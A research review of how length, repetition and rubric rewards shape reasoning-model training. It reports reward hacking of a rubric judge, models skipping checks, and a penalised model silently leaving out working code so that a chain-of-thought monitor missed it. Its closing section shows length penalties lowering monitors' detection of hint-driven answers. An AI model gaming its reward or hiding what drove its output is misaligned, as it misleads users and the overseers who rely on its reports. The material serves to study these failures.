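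The most serious risk is that the model learns to write whatever the judge rewards. Xie and colleagues believe this happened with RaR because its rubric score rewarded visible effort such as rechecking. Self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per response. Their explanation is plausible, since some rubric items explicitly reward extra verification. But they give no loop rate or phrase count for the model trained only on correctness, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero also began to write "wait" much more often, although its training used no judge. It is therefore unclear whether SRaR leads to less looping than ordinary reinforcement learning or only undoes an effect of RaR.

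Xie and colleagues argue that a rollout cannot raise its overall advantage by gaming SRaR's rubric, because the rubric score stays out of the baseline for correct answers. Their formula doesn't support this, since it adds the rubric score directly to the advantage. The model did game the rubric in one of their experiments, which removed the comparison between rollouts. Items that every response satisfied still earned credit, and the model learned to put all its reasoning under one heading, where every token shared that credit. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%. Restoring the comparison prevents this, but a response can still gain from any item that the judge wrongly accepts in some rollouts and not in others.

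Some evidence suggests that SRaR improved the reasoning itself. In a separate check, a language model that saw no rubric judged 85.2% of SRaR's steps correct, compared with 80.8% of RaR's. The check used a model rather than human judges and covered only one response to each of the 30 AIME problems.

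## Reports from training runs: how models satisfy a penalty without reasoning better

Neither a correctness reward nor a length penalty measures whether the text a model stops writing during training was useful. A model can therefore raise its reward by answering before it has worked out the solution, by skipping checks, or by moving its reasoning into text that the penalty doesn't count. Under a repetition penalty, it could also replace repeated text with nonsense. There are good examples of models answering too early and skipping checks, but little evidence of them moving their reasoning or writing nonsense.

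### Answering before the work is done

The MiMo-7B-RL runs penalised length only on mastered problems. Every run that continued long enough ended with the model answering immediately and incorrectly. The researchers could see this because they tracked both accuracy and length during training.

The model got no reward for those wrong answers, so the brevity it had learned on easy problems probably spread to problems that needed more work. Other rewards do encourage guessing. ThinkPrune's hard cap gives full credit to a lucky guess that fits within the limit, and a length penalty on wrong answers can reward the shortest wrong answer in a group.

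### Dropping checks: a length penalty on Qwen3-4B

Two researchers tested whether a length penalty in mathematics training has side effects on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and ran some of the tests on an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as well. The reward was:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

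Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for the same problem, and length includes the chain of thought and the answer. The sigmoid turns z into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a response of average length.

At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for one a standard deviation shorter and 0.71 for one a standard deviation longer. Every correct answer receives more than 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. The researchers did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so α did not cancel as it does under GRPO.

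Their most compressed model wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original. Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold at α = 0.4, and they saw no collapse or degenerate text. However, they sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint, so they could have missed a drop of several points in accuracy.

The clearest example of a model dropping a check came from a spelling test. The model received a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and had to count the spelling errors. The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of attempts. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, accuracy had fallen to 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors.

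If the test had been part of training, the model would have earned more reward by taking this shortcut, even though it lowered accuracy. Suppose the word-by-word answers are one standard deviation longer than average and the paragraph answers one standard deviation shorter. The word-by-word answers, with 94% accuracy, would earn an average reward of 0.67, while the paragraph answers, with 84% accuracy, would earn 0.75.

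The model chose its method at the start of the chain of thought, so the penalty affected how it planned the task as well as when it stopped. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had kept the ability to do the full check. The evidence comes from only one text, with 100 attempts per model. The comparison was with the original model rather than one trained without a penalty, so some of the drop could come from the mathematics training itself.

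There were also signs that models rechecked their work less in mathematics. Arora and Zanette, whose training problems the two researchers reused, had found that a length penalty cut the average number of times a model backtracked on MATH-500 from 19.1 to 6.4. Shorter responses contain fewer backtracks, but in the Qwen3-4B training the model also used "wait" less often per token. The longest correct rollouts used the word at a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short answers also discouraged its use. That may have removed some useful checks, though counting one word isn't enough to tell how many.

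### Leaving out part of the answer

The researchers found a different shortcut in a programming test. The model had to turn one method of a Python class into a standalone function and return the complete code. They sampled 50 responses per task from the original model and two trained versions, one trained for 100 steps without a penalty and the other for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and then 60 at α = 0.6.

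Accuracy dropped sharply on two tasks. The heavily penalised model wrote the new function correctly and started copying the class, but it often stopped just before the old method's position and left out all the methods after that point. The researchers found this by counting how often each method appeared in the output.

None of the missing methods needed any changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed editing, performance recovered completely. They concluded that the model still made the essential changes and skipped only text it would have copied unchanged. But a user who replaced the old class with the new one would lose working code. A language model that read the chains of thought did not detect the omission, because the penalised model never mentioned it.

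The researchers then gave the models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. At α = 0.4, all three models gave terse, flat refusals more often than versions trained without a penalty. The reported statistics imply increases of about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the R1 distillation and 3 for Nemotron. Refusals with an explanation became rarer, so the overall refusal rate changed little, and in different directions for different models. This looks like a change in style more than in what the models were willing to do.

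Finally, a judge compared answers to 100 real user requests from Qwen3-4B and from a version trained without a penalty. It found almost no difference in confident false statements, confusion, hostile tone or the amount of information. The researchers concluded that none of the side effects they found was critically bad. That is fair for small models on these tests, though the missing code would matter in practice.

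### Moving reasoning out of the penalty's reach

If a penalty counts only the chain of thought, a model could avoid it by working out the solution in its final answer instead. Penalties on text after the first answer and on reflection words leave similar loopholes. There seems to be no well-documented case of a model using these loopholes under a length or repetition penalty. The Qwen3-4B penalty counted the chain of thought and the answer together, so moving text between them would not have reduced it.

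In the closest case, a model gamed Xie and colleagues' rubric by putting all its reasoning under one heading. So models can learn to rearrange their reasoning when the reward depends on where it appears.

### Replacing repetition with nonsense

A model could also avoid triggering a repetition detector by writing text that never repeats but means nothing. One practitioner's training log seems to describe this, although the penalty in that run did not act on the reward.

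Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, describes a project on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. An entry in the project's log, *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), covers the reinforcement learning of an 8-billion-parameter model that solves the puzzles by writing code. After about 5,000 steps, the model began to fill its 1,024-token limit with repeated text. Barbadillo turned on a repetition penalty and then also saw gibberish. Barbadillo later examined responses that had hit the limit and found gibberish rather than repeated n-grams, as if one wrong token had led the model away from the task.

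The penalty was a decoding setting. The runs in the log used TRL, a library for training language models, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the repetition penalty among the options that control generation. Barbadillo's to-do list had a separate item for adding a penalty on repeated n-grams to the reward. A later entry, *Iteration 35 fp16 vs bf16*, turns the repetition penalty off by setting it to 1.00.

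The log used settings of 1.05 and 1.02. In the usual multiplicative version, even a setting of 1.05 lowers a raw score of 20 to about 19.05, which makes the token about 2.6 times less likely relative to a token that has not appeared yet. Code repeats many tokens, so the penalty has many chances to cause a mistake, though Lazaridis and colleagues found that a setting of 1.15 did not harm code in another model.

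The gibberish was therefore probably not a learned way to gain reward. Many of the runs also excluded truncated responses from model updates, so those responses could not have been reinforced. A decoding penalty during training can still affect the weights indirectly, because the model learns from the rollouts it produces under that penalty.

Even the link between the penalty and the gibberish is uncertain. Barbadillo changed other settings between runs and doubled the learning rate in the later ones to provoke a collapse. A simpler reward did not prevent the collapse, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model only seemed to delay it. Some configurations did prevent it, but the reward did not improve in those runs.

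*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* shows similar nonsense in a GSM8K solution that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote at training step 188 of 234. Code fragments and words in several scripts interrupt otherwise correct arithmetic. The gibberish didn't appear to help the model, and nothing in the example connects it with a penalty. There still seems to be no documented case of a model learning to write nonsense because its reward penalised repetition.

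### Short reasoning without a length penalty

Short, empty reasoning can also appear when the reward has no length penalty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether content violated a policy. With a reward for the correct label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became a few empty phrases followed by "true" or "false".

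Because there are only two possible labels, the reward is a poor measure of the reasoning. A model can be right by chance, or learn to recognise violations without explaining them. The training algorithm may also have contributed, because Liu and colleagues used a normalisation step from GSPO, an algorithm that tends to shorten output, though they used the step to reduce length bias.

The shorter explanations also made the frequency of factual errors a misleading measure of quality. Errors became rarer during training, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to shorter text with fewer factual statements. The model increasingly produced justifications to fit the label, and its explanations did not become better grounded in the policy.

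To reverse the collapse, they rewarded explanations within a target range of lengths, then added a judge that scored the reasoning against a rubric. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged items that were real violations with the share of violations the model found.

| Model | Reward for label and format | Target length added | Target length and rubric added |
|---|---|---|---|
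| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Longer explanations alone made no difference to Qwen3-8B's accuracy, so the missing words were not limiting it. The rubric helped both models, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report a second case in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with up to 1 more point for using the required format. Partway through training with DAPO, the model stopped reasoning altogether but kept earning the format points.

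Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The model began repeating three or four sentences before its answer. The minimum length produced the same padding that Yeo and colleagues saw with their cosine reward.

Training the model on examples of reasoning before DAPO prevented the collapse. The same training did not prevent it with Dr. GRPO, where the reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither had a date. Both algorithms weight all tokens equally, so the bias towards short correct answers in the original GRPO loss can't explain either result.

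The two prepared models had the same accuracy, 71.4%, although only one gave coherent reasons. A model trained by imitation to give only the answer reached 77.1%. The written reasoning was evidently unnecessary for most of these predictions, and a reward for correct answers did nothing to preserve it.

### Longer reasoning when the reward pays for it

In Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the pressure on length ran the other way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. A judge scored each response against a rubric that changed as the model improved, and a length term discouraged long reasoning:

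reward = outcome + 0.5 × rubric score + 0.15 × (1 − length / 256)

The outcome term mostly rewards a correct answer, with a small part for format. Each token of reasoning lowers the reward by about 0.0006. The rubric has up to five criteria per question, so if they have equal weight, meeting one more adds 0.1. Writing more to meet a criterion therefore raises the reward as long as it takes fewer than about 170 tokens. If the weight on the length term drops from 0.15 to 0.05, the limit rises to about 510.

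The model's behaviour fits this arithmetic. It wrote overlong reasoning to satisfy more of the rubric when the length term had a small weight. A large weight made its reasoning too compressed, and accuracy fell. Responses could not exceed 1,024 tokens, whatever the weight.

Removing the length term lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, from 78.0% to 77.2%, from 65.8% to 64.6%, and from 65.9% to 65.2%. These losses are small enough to be chance. On the second benchmark, giving the length term a weight of 0.05 resulted in 63.7% accuracy, lower than with no length term. The penalty limited the length of the reasoning, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak.

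In the same project, Yu, Feng and colleagues also trained a model with neither a rubric nor a length term. In the example they describe, it wrote a one-line justification and got the answer wrong. So reasoning doesn't get longer just because there is no length penalty. It got longer in the audio experiments because the rubric rewarded more content, and it got shorter in the moderation and forecasting runs, where a correct answer was enough to earn the reward.

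### Telling gaming from efficiency

A short response is therefore not proof that a model gamed a length penalty. The most useful comparison is with the same model trained without the penalty on the same problems for the same number of steps. If its reasoning shrinks just as much, the penalty is not the cause. The refusal and programming tests on Qwen3-4B both included a version trained without the penalty, so they are better evidence of the penalty's effect than the spelling test. In the programming test, however, the version without the penalty trained for 100 steps and the penalised version for 160, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

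Accuracy on the training task alone cannot show whether the lost reasoning mattered. Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores seemed to hold while it skipped work on spelling and code. Tasks that require attention to every part of a long input are more likely to expose such shortcuts. A model that has become more efficient should do as well on these tasks as before, with fewer tokens.

Changing the task can show what the model has lost. An instruction to work step by step restored the full spelling check, so the penalty had changed the model's default approach rather than removed a skill. Reordering the code showed that the model dropped methods only when they needed no changes. If neither kind of change restores performance, the model may have lost the ability.

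Developers should also check the remaining text. Repeated sentences, nonsense and reasons with no basis in the question suggest that the model is meeting a requirement without doing the reasoning. Developers should count tokens in the answer as well as in the chain of thought, in case the model has moved its reasoning into the answer. They should also count errors per factual claim instead of per response, since a model that says almost nothing will make few errors.

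## Loop rates before and after treatment: is the cause removed or only the visible repetition?

A falling loop rate can mean that a model now makes progress where it used to get stuck, or only that it no longer repeats itself in a form the detector recognises. In the star-graph arithmetic, a penalty on resets would end every loop and still leave the model guessing among five branches. A real cure would have to pass five tests:

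- Loops become rarer on prompts that played no part in the treatment, and at low temperature, where they are most common.
- Semantic loops do not take the place of verbatim ones.
- The model gives more correct answers.
- The improvement survives a longer token limit, since a short one can end a response before it starts to loop.
- The improvement survives after the penalty is withdrawn.

None of the treatments below passes all five, in several cases because nobody ran the test.

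### LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking: most of the fall came before the penalty

Liquid AI measured the share of doom loops after each training stage of this small model, on a set of representative prompts.

| Stage | What the model learned from | Loop rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | general data with reasoning traces included | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | synthetic reasoning traces to imitate | 14.98% |
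| Preference training | pairs of better and worse responses | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | verifiable rewards, with an n-gram repetition penalty early on | 0.36% |

Preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, the model wrote six candidates, one of them with greedy decoding, and a judge scored them. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen response. If a candidate looped, it became the rejected response regardless of its score; otherwise, the lowest-scoring candidate did.

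The loop rate fell by 15.38 percentage points in total, 11.42 of them before reinforcement learning began. Preference training accounts for 10.66. Reinforcement learning had a larger relative effect, removing 92% of the remaining loops, compared with 71% for preference training. But Liquid AI reports no run without the n-gram penalty, so the penalty's effect can't be separated from that of the correctness reward, which can also discourage loops that never reach an answer. The training recipe also lists excluding overlong rollouts from the update, which would keep both the penalty and the reward from acting on the longest loops.

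If the penalty ended before the stage did, the 0.36% suggests that the loops did not return during the rest of the training. The announcement omits when the penalty ended and includes no figures for semantic loops or for longer limits.

### Antidoom: retraining the token that starts a loop

Six months later Liquid AI published Antidoom, which uses no reward at all. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers prompts chosen to provoke loops, at low temperature.
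2. A program finds each loop and marks the first token of the first repeat.
3. At that position, the program collects up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely.
4. Training makes those alternatives more probable than the marked token and holds the rest of the vocabulary close to where it was.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" was the most common token at the start of a loop, accounting for 11.4% of cases. "Alternatively" started 3.2% of loops and "Wait" 2.6%, so a penalty on reflection words would have missed most of them.

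The share of responses that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on the LFM model, and from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose on both. Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to reduced looping, because the training pairs contain no new mathematics or programming. The effect of temperature supports this explanation. Before treatment, the LFM model's scores improved as a higher temperature made loops rarer. After treatment, both models did best near greedy decoding and lost accuracy as the temperature approached 1.

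Some loops had therefore kept the model from reaching answers it was already capable of finding. They resemble the version of the star graph with no hard choice, where a little randomness was enough for the model to find the goal. Preventing the repetition in these loops nearly removes the problem.

Other results suggest that the treatment may not remove the cause. After one round of Antidoom, different tokens can start loops, and Liquid AI suggests further rounds to catch them. Training also has to stop early, typically once the alternatives beat the marked token in 35% of the samples, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. One would expect these results if the method stops particular tokens from starting loops but leaves the model uncertain about what to do next.

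Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-4B and tested the result on 400 new prompts. They also recorded how many responses ended on their own instead of reaching the token limit.

| Qwen3.5-4B, 400 responses | Loops by Antidoom's detector | Loops by Lazaridis and colleagues' detector | Ended by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 181 | 74 | 95 |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 189 |
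| Antidoom, full pass through the data | 26 | 23 | not given |
| Direct edit of 100 neurons | 104 | 42 | 166 |

When training was stopped early, Antidoom removed every detected loop, but 211 of the 400 responses still hit the length limit. Of the 181 responses that had looped before, 68 now ended on their own and 113 did not. Those 113 could contain semantic loops or sound reasoning that needed more room, and telling which would require rerunning them with a longer limit or reading the text. Accuracy on seven benchmarks held steady, whereas Liquid AI had reported a marked rise. Training on the full pass through the data sharply lowered six of the seven scores.

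The method also depends on finding enough loops to learn from. On Gemma 4 E4B, one of the family's two small models, the same procedure produced about 2,000 training pairs instead of 20,000. The treated model looped in 18 of 96 test responses, the same number as before treatment. Four of the original loops disappeared, and four new ones appeared.

### Editing a few weights in Gemma 4

The direct edit in the table is Lazaridis and colleagues' method, which needs no training. They recorded a looping response and ranked the model's internal units by how strongly each supported the next token of the loop. They then zeroed, inverted or amplified the top-ranked units and kept the edit that worked best over complete responses. In the Gemma 4 family, they changed two neurons in E2B, three in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model. In the 26-billion-parameter model, which sends each token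 through a few of its expert modules, they switched off three of the 3,840 experts.

They chose the edits using eight prompts and tested them on six others with new random seeds. Each model generated 96 responses before the edit and 96 after.

| Model | Loops before | Loops after | Ended by themselves before | Ended by themselves after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 90 | 81 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 | 85 | 87 |
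| 26B | 9 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| All, of 384 | 46 | 12 | 282 | 278 |

The fall from 46 loops to 12 is weaker evidence than it appears that the edits reduce looping on unseen prompts. Four of the six test prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and every loop occurred on those four. The other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, were new but produced no loops before or after the edits, so they could not show an improvement. When the researchers allowed for chance in the choice of prompts, the overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points (interval 1.8 to 18.0), but the interval for each individual model included zero.

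Results on the original prompts can be misleading. Editing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops on those prompts, but only cut loops from 6 to 4 on the test prompts, because it stopped five and caused three. The chosen edits clearly reduced loops more than random edits of the same size in E4B and, with reasoning on, in the 31B model. They did not in the 26B model, so the three experts may have no special role in looping.

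Fewer loops didn't mean more finished responses. This is unsurprising for E4B, since at least 8 of its 18 looping responses had ended anyway. With reasoning on, the 31B model's loops fell from 13 to 3 in 48 responses, but the number of responses that ended by themselves rose only from 11 to 13. Its lists gained about five distinct entries on average, so the edit brought some real progress. E2B got worse with reasoning on, finishing 33 responses instead of 44 and listing about 13 fewer distinct items.

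The limit in these tests was 1,536 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two small models kept their improvement, but the two larger ones often began the self-correction described earlier. One response from the 31B model used thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of *The Wire*, and continued after including the words "I am looping". Some of these responses eventually repeated text verbatim. Others kept rephrasing their doubts until they reached the limit, and the detector does not count those as loops.

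The likely cause in these cases is a missing fact, which an edit that targets repetition cannot supply. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to suppress the self-correction itself by switching off experts associated with it in the 26B model. The late verbatim loops disappeared, but the model began to fail on prompts it had previously handled well. The same experts may also take part in ordinary checking.

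### How much the detectors miss

All these rates depend on the detectors, which Lazaridis and colleagues checked against human judgement. Without seeing the detectors' results, reviewers classed 44 of 81 responses as repetitive. The reviewers disagreed at first on 12 of the 81.

| Detector | Repetitive responses found, of 44 | False alarms, of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 36 | 5 |
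| Antidoom | 26 | 1 |

Antidoom's detector missed 12 lists that ended up repeating one answer and 6 responses that repeated long blocks of text. The other detector also missed long repeated blocks, and most of its false alarms came from counting layout as repeated entries.

If a developer uses the same detector to build the training data and to measure the result, the treatment can look complete even though loops the detector misses remain. The count of zero on the 400 Qwen prompts is more convincing because two different detectors produced it. The audit can't be used to correct published loop rates because the researchers selected its 81 responses to include many of each kind.

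### Repeated answers after mathematics training

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a Qwen3.5-4B model in *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) often reached a conclusion and then kept printing its boxed final answer. One response repeated "106" until it ran out of tokens. The model gave at least five boxed answers in 84.5% of responses, and the average was 628. More than two-thirds of responses hit the 16,384-token limit.

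Doubling the token limit barely changed accuracy across three mathematics contests, from 52.1% to 51.6%. The extra tokens mostly prolonged the repetition, so the original limit had not been cutting the model off shortly before it reached a solution.

The treatment uses correct rollouts saved from earlier in the same training run. A reviewing model marks the passages worth imitating, and the trained model learns only from those, with the rest of the rollout kept as context. The reviewing model leaves repeated answers unmarked, so the trained model doesn't imitate them, but it isn't penalized for them either.

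| Qwen3.5-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with five or more boxed answers | 84.5% | 21.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,895 | 9,778 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.4% | 60.9% |
| AIME 2026 | 48.5% | 68.3% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 62.2% | 61.7% |

The gain in accuracy is large, but it may not all come from less repetition. The model also trained on correct solutions, and no comparison run trained this model to imitate the same rollouts in full. Accuracy on HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, did not improve. About a fifth of responses still repeated the answer, and *ROSS* gives no results for the treated model with the doubled limit.

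### Agents that repeat an action

Agents, which work on a task by calling software tools and reading the results, show most clearly what a model does instead of looping. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and result. A program can check this exactly, so there is no threshold to choose.

Qwen3-8B looped on 57.3% of 300 unseen tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tool-use exercises. The model used greedy decoding, and a summary replaced older parts of its history whenever the text grew past about 4,000 tokens.

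One treatment was GRPO with a penalty on every repeated action. The other, DeLoop, applies DPO to the agent's own mistakes. The rejected choice is a repeated action, and the chosen one is the first later action in the same rollout that differs from it and does not repeat an earlier result.

| Qwen3-8B | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
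| GRPO with penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Both treatments reduced looping on unseen tasks with greedy decoding, and neither noticeably changed how many tasks the agent solved. To see what had replaced the loops, Chen, Singh and colleagues had each model choose the next action at 250 points where an agent had looped.

| Next action | Untreated | GRPO with penalty | DeLoop |
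|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the earlier call | 15.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Takes the action that later broke the loop | 20.8% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Ends the task | 3.6% | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| Does something else | 45.2% | 32.0% | 33.2% |
| Writes an unreadable action | 14.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The penalised model repeated itself about a third as often as before, but it was no more likely to take the action that had worked. Instead, it mostly ended the task, which it did seven times as often as before. The number of actions that the software could not read rose from 37 to 44, which may be chance.

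Giving up early can still be sensible if further steps would not have helped. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the DeLoop agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its attempts at these tasks, averaging 2.7 steps, while the untreated agent also solved 30.1% but averaged 13.0 steps. The extra steps were wasted, but removing them did not enable the small model to solve tasks it could not do before. Larger models did solve more tasks with DeLoop. Qwen3-14B went from 45.1% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%, so some of their loops had kept them from solving tasks they were capable of.

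Pushed further, the treatment produces an agent that hardly acts. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of tasks, but it took 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. Chen, Singh and colleagues derive a general limit for agents that cannot tell a repeat from a new action:

expected actions ≤ ε / δ

Here δ is the lowest probability that an action is a repeat, and ε is the average number of repeats per task. The formula covers actions after the first summary, excluding those that inspect the task's state or end the task. If every action has at least a 20% chance of being a repeat, an agent that averages 0.1 repeats per task can take at most 0.5 of these actions per task on average. A very low loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps.

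DeLoop shortened the work, but it also reduced repetition in tasks that still ran long. Between the eleventh and fifteenth steps of those tasks, repeats fell from 32.8% of actions to 7.0%. Near-duplicate calls also fell, from 34.3% of actions to 19.0%, so the agent didn't switch to disguised repeats. However, DeLoop also reduced repeats that can be useful, those where the call's result has changed, from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%.

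A simple software block that refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning reduced the visible repetition without changing the model's behaviour. Loops among the calls that actually ran fell to 5.7% of tasks, slightly below DeLoop's rate. But the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. With DeLoop it tried in 13.6%, so DeLoop had changed the model's behaviour.

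The same project comes closest to a withdrawal test. After DeLoop training, the researchers trained the model further to imitate successful solutions. Its loop rate in a separate evaluation rose from 6.5% to 29.7%, and another round of DeLoop reduced it to 2.3%. The test is imperfect because successful solutions can themselves contain loops, and the original treatment was preference training rather than a penalty. Still, it shows that later training can reverse the improvement. The compression of MiMo-7B-RL similarly faded under a plain correctness reward.

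### Decoding penalties

A decoding penalty does not remove the cause of loops, so they can return when a user turns it off. Measuring the effect of training therefore requires counting loops without a decoding penalty. Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards used one in its evaluation. Decoding penalties can still be useful in practice, depending on how well they distinguish loops from legitimate repetition.

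Standard repetition penalties are bad at stopping loops. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B with a frequency penalty and greedy decoding. The model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then started repeating another. On long responses, such a penalty eventually suppresses common words that the model needs.

Their alternative, the LZ penalty, is based on Lempel-Ziv file compression, which replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to its earlier copy. The penalty calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text and favours tokens that add more. A token that extends a copy adds few bits or none, so it becomes less likely to be chosen. Ginart and colleagues report that with the LZ penalty, open reasoning models could use greedy decoding without degenerate repetition or loss of capability, while the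 standard penalties left repetition rates of up to 4% or more. They expect weaker results when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explain why a fixed penalty often fails. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability such as 0.9. Once the next token of a loop reaches 0.9 alone, it is the only candidate, and the model cannot leave the loop at that point. If a penalty subtracts 2 from the token's score, the same thing happens once the token's probability before the penalty reaches 0.985, and long loops often exceed that.

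DRY's penalty grows with the length of the copied text, so it should eventually break any loop. To protect formatting, however, it stops counting a match at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. If the longest stretch between such marks is *g* tokens, the default settings cap the penalty, for *g* of at least 3, at:

maximum penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3)

Chen and Wang tested eleven models on repeated passages where the models had got stuck under top-p sampling. With DRY switched on, the models still got stuck on 61% of the passages with six-token stretches, compared with 0.2% of those with eight-token stretches. DRY's penalty is 4.3 for six tokens and 13.1 for eight. Short stretches are typical of structured data and dialogue.

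DRY also interferes with reasoning, lowering accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations constantly reuse expressions. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Letting matches run across the formatting marks removed the remaining loops but roughly halved the share of valid JSON output. DRY can cause similar errors in code, such as the invented Rust command `writable!`.

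Chen and Wang got better results by replacing DRY's length rule with a more selective one that counts how often the same token has already followed the same 24 tokens. Accuracy on the two mathematics sets returned to its normal level, and only one of 1,800 structured responses looped until it reached the limit. However, models still did worse when asked to copy text. On a stricter set of copying tasks, two models succeeded in 76 and 62 of 160 attempts, compared with 126 and 120 under their normal settings.

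Token-level penalties may not reduce looping when the repeated unit is an action. In Chen, Singh and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3-8B agent looped in 65.7% of tasks with a multiplicative penalty of 1.2, compared with 57.3% without it. The agent still solved slightly more tasks with the penalty, 29.0% instead of 25.1%.

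## What shortened reasoning leaves out: tests with outside readers

Developers use chains of thought to find out why a model acted as it did, often by having a second language model, called a monitor, read them. A penalty that shortens reasoning might make the text clearer by removing filler, but it might also remove the sentences that show what drove the answer.

Suppose a question comes with a note that a professor favours option C, and the model picks C because of it. If one sentence in the chain of thought says this, deleting it leaves the answer unchanged and saves perhaps 20 tokens, just as deleting a redundant check would, so the training reward is the same for either deletion. In the programming test on Qwen3-4B described earlier, a monitor missed the omitted code because the penalised model never mentioned leaving it out.

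### Readable text and revealing text

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. Three clear sentences are legible but have poor coverage if the model needed thirty steps.

Illegible text can also matter to the answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examines 14 models and finds that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then answer coherently. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero without a length penalty, so illegible reasoning can arise without one.

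Even readable, complete reasoning may not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models from each step of their reasoning, 50 times per step, and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. A step counts as consequential if it changes that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a model wrote two sentences that began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested an error. The first check changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

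A penalty on reflection words would treat those two sentences the same, and an outside reader does little better. Du and colleagues trained models to identify consequential steps from the text of Qwen3-1.7B's responses. On held-out problems, these models reached about half of the best achievable score for responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% for those that ended in a correct one.

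This complicates the claim that compression removes mostly filler. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a training method that cut uses of "But" by 79% and "Wait" by 86%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The paper concludes that the method mainly removes unnecessary hedging and backtracking. The accuracy figures support this for problem solving, but they don't show whether a monitor could still tell how the model reached its answers, since a sentence that doesn't help produce the answer can still reveal the model's motive.

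### Misleading hints and a length-matched control

*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, from July 2026, directly tests how a length penalty affects monitoring. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with the penalty and put misleading hints in questions. A monitor then read the chains of thought for signs that a hint had influenced the answer.

| Model | Detection before the penalty | Detection after |
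|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69% | 49% |

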